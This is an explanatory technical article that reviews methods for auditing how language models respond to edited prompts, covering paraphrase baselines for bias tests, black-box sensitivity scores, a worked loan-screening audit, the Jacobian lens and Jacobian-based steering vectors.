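In *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026), the evidence comes from edits alone. The paper uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. In 341 pairs, the second version has different names for the characters. In the other 336, it has the same numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The correct answer stays the same in every pair. The table shows how often a model solved the original but not the edited version:

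| Model | New names | Reformatted numbers | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These are percentages of all pairs, including problems the model got wrong in their original form. They also leave out changes from wrong to right, so they don't show how far accuracy fell.

The effect of reformatting numbers is suspiciously large. Even if Mistral solved 75% of the original problems, it lost 84% of those correct answers when "$5" became "5 dollars". Part of the drop could be a marking error. A model that is given "5 dollars" may write "5 dollars" as its final answer, and a program that checks for "5" might mark that wrong. Reading a sample of the failures would show whether this happened.

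The effect of new names is more believable, but it may have little to do with the names themselves. If a model had a 75% chance of solving each problem under any wording, an arbitrary rewording would turn a right answer into a wrong one on $0.75 \times 0.25$, or 19%, of problems. This is similar to the 18% to 27% in the table, although real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers the figure. Changing names also did less damage than reformatting numbers in all three models, so the results give no reason to think the models are especially sensitive to names.

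*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out another difficulty with tests of this kind. A word problem requires both arithmetic and several steps of reasoning, so a failure after rewording could come from a weakness in either. The same applies to GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark with many versions of each question generated from a template. Models' results on it vary considerably from version to version.

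Han and colleagues also looked for where in the network the failures arise. One layer at a time, they replaced the model's hidden states on the edited problem with those from the original. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama 3, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen2.5. They describe these results as three types of failure, although each type is based on a single model. Adding an average correction to the hidden states repaired 12% of Llama 3's failures, 7% of Qwen2.5's and 5% of Mistral's.

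### What harmless rewording would have done

Editing a text to change one feature always changes the wording too, so the effect needs to be compared with that of paraphrases that leave the feature unchanged. If swapping "he" for "she" changes 12 answers in 100 and harmless rewording changes 11, there is almost no evidence that the model's answers depend on gender.

Yang and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. They took 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis for which the patient's gender should make no difference. They swapped the gendered words and, separately, had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence. The models were two versions of DeepSeek-R1:

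| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

The difference for the smaller model is well within what chance would produce, and the difference for the larger one, though statistically significant, amounts to only about 13 questions. Without the baseline, someone could easily have reported that the smaller model depends more on gender.

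A paraphrase used for comparison has to change about as many tokens as the edit being tested. On a question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A gender swap may change only one or two words, so comparing it with a complete paraphrase would make the model look less sensitive to gender than it is.

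Yang and colleagues rechecked MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence doctors. They tested four edits on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Two swapped or removed signs of gender, one added uncertain phrases such as "I think", and one added colorful language such as exclamations. The edits had a larger effect than matched paraphrases in only 5 of 120 tests, all of which involved colorful language on the 8B model.

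Running the unchanged prompt several times is not a sufficient baseline. Models that sample their answers vary from run to run, and the effect of the edit exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. But in 12 of those 14, the effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests also use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

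A test this strict might miss real effects, so the researchers checked it on an obvious one. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gendered words changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than rewording did. Smaller effects would be hard to detect with only 100 descriptions. Some paraphrases may change the meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide a real effect. Finding no detectable effect of the gender edits beyond rewording therefore doesn't rule out an effect of gender.

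### An effect with a direction

A count of flips can also hide a real bias because it ignores direction. Rewording pushes some answers towards "yes" and others towards "no", while changing the gender might push nearly all of them the same way, yet both edits could flip the same number of answers.

Yang and colleagues used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses to test which way a change of gender shifts a model's answer. They asked Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B for the person's profession and scored the answer as the logit of "professor" minus the logit of "nurse". Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the score by about 0.5 relative to the paraphrase baseline, and the opposite change raised it by about the same amount. The shift was again about 0.5 in both models on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, so the effect is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

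Few decisions changed, because the gaps varied with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The gender swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did, or about 30 biographies. In the smaller set, the extra flips for Qwen3 8B were no longer statistically significant, although the shift in the gap was still clear. A shift of 0.5 matters mainly when the model is undecided, where it lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% if only two answers are possible.

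DiscrimEval describes 70 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, and varies the person's race, gender and age. For Llama 3.1 70B, changing a 60-year-old white man to a Black man of the same age raised the logit gap in favor of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues found that neither this change nor any of 13 others exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but the question of direction complicates this result too.

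However, those tests compared the size of the changes but not their direction. Paraphrases might move individual answers just as far and still average out to nearly zero, while changing the person's race moves the average by 1.00. Comparing the average signed shifts would show whether the model systematically favors one group. The tests do show that a single decision that changes with the person's race is weak evidence of bias, since a paraphrase could have changed it too.

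For another data set, on pain treatment, the researchers did test the direction of the effect. An earlier study had found several differences between racial groups in GPT-2 Large, and the researchers reproduced some of them. But when they measured the signed effect of race against matched paraphrases, they found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 Large, Qwen3 8B or Qwen3 32B. This test used 50 patient descriptions, too few to rule out a small effect.

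### Auditing a model without its gradients

Many commercial models return only text, so an auditor can't compute a gradient. If the provider also reports the probabilities of the two answers, the auditor can calculate the logit gap exactly, as $\log p_A - \log p_B$, and see how an edit changes it. Otherwise, the auditor has to sample responses and compare them.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a way to do this for every word in a prompt. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, replaces the small step in a derivative with a swap to a similar word. GPT-4 suggests several substitutes for each word. The auditor samples many responses to the original prompt, $Y$, and many to each edited prompt, $Y'$, and turns all the responses into embeddings. The score for one substitute is the energy distance,

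$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y, Y') - \bar d(Y, Y) - \bar d(Y', Y')$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between responses from the two sets in brackets. Subtracting the distances within each set removes the variation that would occur without any edit.

The formula is easy to interpret when there are only two possible responses, a distance of 1 apart. If the model rejects an application in a share $p$ of the original runs and a share $q$ of the edited runs, the energy distance is $2(p-q)^2$. A change in the rejection rate from 50% to 70% gives 0.08, and so does a change from 50% to 30%, because the score, like the gradient norm, doesn't show the direction of a change.

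To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the method shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. The published code samples 40 responses to each prompt by default, which is too few for the rise from 50% to 70% to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Even with that sample size, testing 100 words with three substitutes each takes about 12,000 responses.

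A word's final score and p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) are both averages over its substitutes. Averaging p-values can hide a strong effect. If one substitute has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.6, the average is 0.4, which looks like no effect.

One of the paper's illustrations highlights a person's name in a request for legal advice, where the name should be irrelevant. This result came from edits, which makes it closer to a real test than the "Columbia" example, but it is only one example. In an example with a patient's medical notes, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect.

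Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 0.14. They take this as evidence that the models depend on different words. Noisy scores would also produce low correlations, and noise is a plausible explanation given the lack of significant words in the medical example. Ranking the words twice with the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

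The method compares results against repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, a baseline that Yang and colleagues found too weak. Its scores for other words in the same prompt are a better comparison. If swapping a name changes the responses no more than swapping "currently" for "presently" does, the name has no special effect. But names don't have synonyms, and a suggested substitute may have the same gender or ethnic associations as the original. An auditor who wants to test the effect of gender or ethnic background should choose the replacement names by hand.

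### A worked audit

Suppose a lender uses an open-weight model to screen loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's decisions depend on anything they shouldn't. The auditor starts with 100 applications and uses an answer score, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" at the point where the model gives its decision. These two tokens should have nearly all the probability there. If the model often writes something else first, the prompt has to ask for a one-word answer.

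One backward pass per application gives a gradient for every token. The auditor averages the gradient norms for each field of the form and ranks the fields. Employment and income take the top two places, as they should, but the first name comes third.

Next, the auditor lists ten features that should not affect the decision and writes down why before making any edits. Five, including the first name, come from near the top of the ranking. The other five come from further down, because a gradient can be small at a word the model relies on. If the low-ranked features affect the decision just as often, the gradients haven't helped the search.

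To test for an effect of gender, the auditor then takes applications with no other sign of gender and replaces the men's names with 20 common women's names. Using 20 names makes it less likely that one unusual name explains the result. The auditor pairs each edited application with a paraphrase that changes the same number of tokens elsewhere in the form, and a person checks that the paraphrase keeps the meaning. As a check on the whole procedure, changing "employed" to "unemployed" should lower the score a lot, and changing one digit of the reference number should hardly affect it.

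With ten features and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and none of the features matter. The auditor therefore takes any feature that stands out, here the first name, and repeats the test on 200 new applications from men. The results might look like this:

| | Name changed | Harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that changed | 24 | 22 |
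| Changed from "yes" to "no" | 17 | 11 |
| Changed from "no" to "yes" | 7 | 11 |
| Average change in the logit gap | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The overall rates of changed decisions, 12% and 11%, do not indicate a problem. The 17 to 7 split is suggestive, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The logit gap is much stronger evidence. If the two kinds of change are independent, the 0.40 difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.10, so it is four standard errors from zero.

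The auditor can conclude that a woman's name lowers this model's score on this form. For a borderline applicant, the probability of "yes" would fall from 50% to 40%, while a clear acceptance or rejection would hardly be affected. Because templates can also change answers, the auditor should repeat the name swaps with the form's fields in a different order. If the shift disappears, the lender would still need to test other layouts before relying on the new one to prevent it.

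## What do Jacobians taken inside the model add?

An auditor who finds that a woman's name lowers a loan score may want to know why. The model may infer the applicant's gender from the name, or it may respond to something else, such as how common the name is. A sensitivity map of the input can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only each token's total effect.

Jacobians that start from a middle layer give more detail than those that start from the embeddings. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from the embeddings to the output is the product of one from the embeddings to the middle layer and one from there to the output. In the toy model, a unit step along the first coordinate raises the logit gap by 2. Suppose the step acts through two numbers in a middle layer, raising each by 1, and the gap changes by +3 per unit of the first number and −1 per unit of the second.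 The input gradient shows only the total of 2, while the middle-layer gradient shows two effects that partly cancel. The middle-layer gradient also shows which internal directions can no longer affect the answer to first order, even if they hold a lot of information about the prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use these Jacobians to turn a hidden state into a list of words. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their tool is the Jacobian lens:

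1. Pick a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$ in a prompt. Compute the Jacobian of the final-layer hidden state at $t$, and at each later position $t'$, with respect to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$.
2. Average these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text.
3. Multiply the hidden state of interest by the averaged matrix.
4. Apply the model's usual last steps (normalisation, the matrix $W$ and softmax) and list the tokens with the highest scores.

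In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The lens includes later positions to detect words the model might say eventually, as well as the next one. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the use of that word in one prompt. An older tool, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$ and applies the last steps directly. It works well near the end of the network, where hidden states already resemble the final one.

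Building the matrix takes a full set of backward passes for every prompt, as *Anthropic's J-lens* explains. After that, reading a hidden state takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

Each token also has its own direction in the middle layer, given by the matching row of $WJ_\ell$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order, a step in this direction raises the token's score most on average. However, *REVEAL* (2026) warns that averaging hidden-state Jacobians isn't the same as averaging the derivatives of the logits, because the final normalisation rescales each hidden state by a different amount.

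### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the answer depended on this concept, they swapped the hidden state's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position, leaving everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. The model's top answer changed to "6".

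They repeated the test on 50 questions that each needed one unstated intermediate fact, each time swapping in a randomly chosen replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement was the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions of the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

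Another experiment represented each concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. The researchers split that average into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance but had most of the effect on 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Lens directions of the two words | 60% |
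| Lens part of the averaged hidden state | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The swaps worked less often in a broader test that used the same replacement in several different questions. For example, swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap, especially number words.

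### A word in the lens may have no effect

Finding a concept in the lens doesn't show that the answer depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages and swapped the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks.

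The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. They appeared when the model was asked for the count. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeats the experiments on models that run the same layers several times, and only one of them, Ouro, showed this difference between the tasks.

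Some of the lens's gaps come from its design. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token and works best in a certain range of layers. In roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers, its output was mostly uninterpretable.

### What averaging loses

An average of Jacobians can lack a property that each of them has. Suppose the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ for one prompt and $\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$ for another. Each stretches one coordinate direction three times as much as the other. Their average, $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, stretches all directions equally.

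*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* gives a formula for what survives. For an input direction $v$ of length one, the size of the averaged response is

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is from one later position to the next, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across prompts. Both consistency terms lie between 0 and 1. Here are three directions whose effects are the same at every position ($\rho_\tau = 1$) but may differ between prompts:

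| Effect in half the prompts | Effect in the other half | Average size $a$ | Consistency $\rho_c$ | Response of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +5 | −3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| +5 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The direction in the bottom row has the largest effect in any one prompt but disappears from the average. This is a serious limitation for studying wording, because a template that helps with one question often hurts with another, and an averaged Jacobian tends to leave out such effects.

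The same paper compares individual Jacobians with their mean in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. It concludes that the mean's singular values and directions can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices. But the comparison uses two-dimensional plots, which don't show how much the words the lens produces would change. It also covers only effects one token ahead, while the lens averages over many later positions.

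The researchers tested the formula itself on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they could control how long each hidden variable lasted and how consistent its effects were. The lens ranked the variables in nearly the order the formula predicted. We don't know how well the formula's predictions hold for a large language model.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the average more favourably, as the best linear approximation to the rest of the network. If hidden states were Gaussian, this would follow from Stein's lemma, by which the average slope of a function equals the slope of its best-fitting straight line. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few numbers many times larger than the rest. The average is therefore not guaranteed to be the best linear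 approximation, but it could still be a fair one in practice.

### Replications and a review

Anthropic published invited commentaries on the lens from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's group built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the findings. But on some of the group's prompts, swapping the answer's direction worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept's direction, so the evidence that the model computes the concept first is weaker for Qwen than for Claude.

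Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and he recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He expects these errors to matter more for swaps than for reading, because a swap adds the error in the direction to the hidden state.

A reader replied to Nanda's review with a test of whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5 7B had silently followed a hint in its prompt, the kind of hidden dependence an auditor looks for. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-count method scored 0.690, a smaller advantage than the reader had required in advance. On control texts with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader considered no better than chance. The test therefore didn't clearly show the false reports Nanda expected or a benefit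 over reading the text.

Another independent replication reported success on five of six main findings in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. An attempt on GPT-2 failed. It compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Building the Jacobian lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help.

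Predicting the next token isn't the Jacobian lens's main purpose, but it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions later, which is much closer to that purpose. One reason may be that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. GPT-2 medium also has only 355 million parameters, so it may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens revealed in Claude. A Jacobian lens for a small model needs testing against the logit lens before anyone relies on it.

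### Changing behaviour with one prompt's Jacobian

The Jacobian for a single prompt keeps the effects that averaging cancels. Researchers use these Jacobians to choose steering vectors, which they add to a hidden state to change what the model does.

Power steering takes the top singular directions of the Jacobian between two layers. It finds them by power iteration, which takes about as much computation as 15 forward passes per pair of layers. The method's developer tried it on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", after examples that gave answers without working. The model copied the pattern and usually guessed wrong. The best vector from a search over 378 pairs of layers made it write out the steps:

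| Problems | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used in the search | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The model could already multiply, so the vector seems to have switched on an existing ability. Choosing the best of many vectors probably inflates the result in the first row, but the gains on other arithmetic problems are too large to be luck.

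In Qwen3 8B, lower-ranked directions sometimes changed the predictions more than the top one did. The sign of each singular vector is also arbitrary, and the opposite vector may have a different effect, but the developer tested only one of the two.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, start from a chosen change and look for the step that disturbs the rest of the prediction least. Let $q$ be the gradient of a concept's score with respect to the hidden state, and let $G$ be the pullback metric at that layer. The step $\delta$ has to satisfy $q\cdot\delta = \rho$, where $\rho$ is the desired change in the score, and keep the estimated KL divergence, $\tfrac12\delta^TG\delta$, as small as possible. When $G$ is invertible, the solution is

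$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{q^TG^{-1}q}\,G^{-1}q$$

The same algebra, with the proxy's metric $B$ in place of $G$, gave the rewording that changes an answer most for a given change of meaning. Suppose $q = (1,1)$, $G = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$ and $\rho = 1$. A step along $q$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with an estimated divergence of 0.53. The best step is about $(0.06, 0.94)$. Its estimated divergence is only 0.12 because it moves mostly along the coordinate that hardly affects the prediction.

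Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and compared methods at equal changes in the concept's probability. They measured the side effect as the KL divergence among all words outside the concept. On GPT-2 Small, five existing methods had median side effects 1.4 to 6.5 times as large as FishBack's. In the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they were 1.8 to 3.6 times as large.

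Much of that advantage comes from the metric. Replacing $G$ with ordinary distance made the median side effect 1.3 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times on Llama and 2.5 times on Qwen. The difference was not significant in the deepest layers tested in the two larger models. The comparisons exclude cases where either method failed to reach the target. They also cover only three verb forms, which is a narrow test for a method meant to control behaviour in general.

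### Internal directions that no sentence produces

None of these methods shows that a change of wording would have the same effect. A middle-layer hidden state can move in thousands of directions, but a real text produces only one hidden state at each position. In the toy model, the middle layer might contain a third number that changes the logit gap by 5 per unit but that no input affects. The logit gap would be most sensitive to that internal direction, even though no change of wording could move the hidden state along it.

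The spider experiment has this limitation. After the swap, the later layers received "ant" even though the prompt was about an animal that spins webs. The answer "6" shows how those layers use "ant", but there may be no text that produces the same hidden states. A prompt that makes the model represent an ant would normally ask about one, so it would fall outside the set of prompts that preserve the original's meaning.

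The reachable set is the set of hidden states that permitted rewordings produce, and running the model on such rewordings samples it. For each rewording, one can take the dot product of the change in the middle-layer hidden state and the gradient of the logit gap with respect to that state. If the result is near zero, the rewording has little first-order effect on the logit gap through that state.

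Internal changes are most useful after an edit to the text has had an effect. Suppose replacing men's names with women's lowers a loan model's logit gap by 0.40 on average. The auditor can keep the women's names and swap the "woman" and "man" directions inside the model. If the gap recovers by 0.35, while equally large changes in unrelated directions barely change it, the names probably act through the model's representation of gender. If the gap hardly recovers, the names may affect it in another way, or the lens may have given a poor direction for gender.
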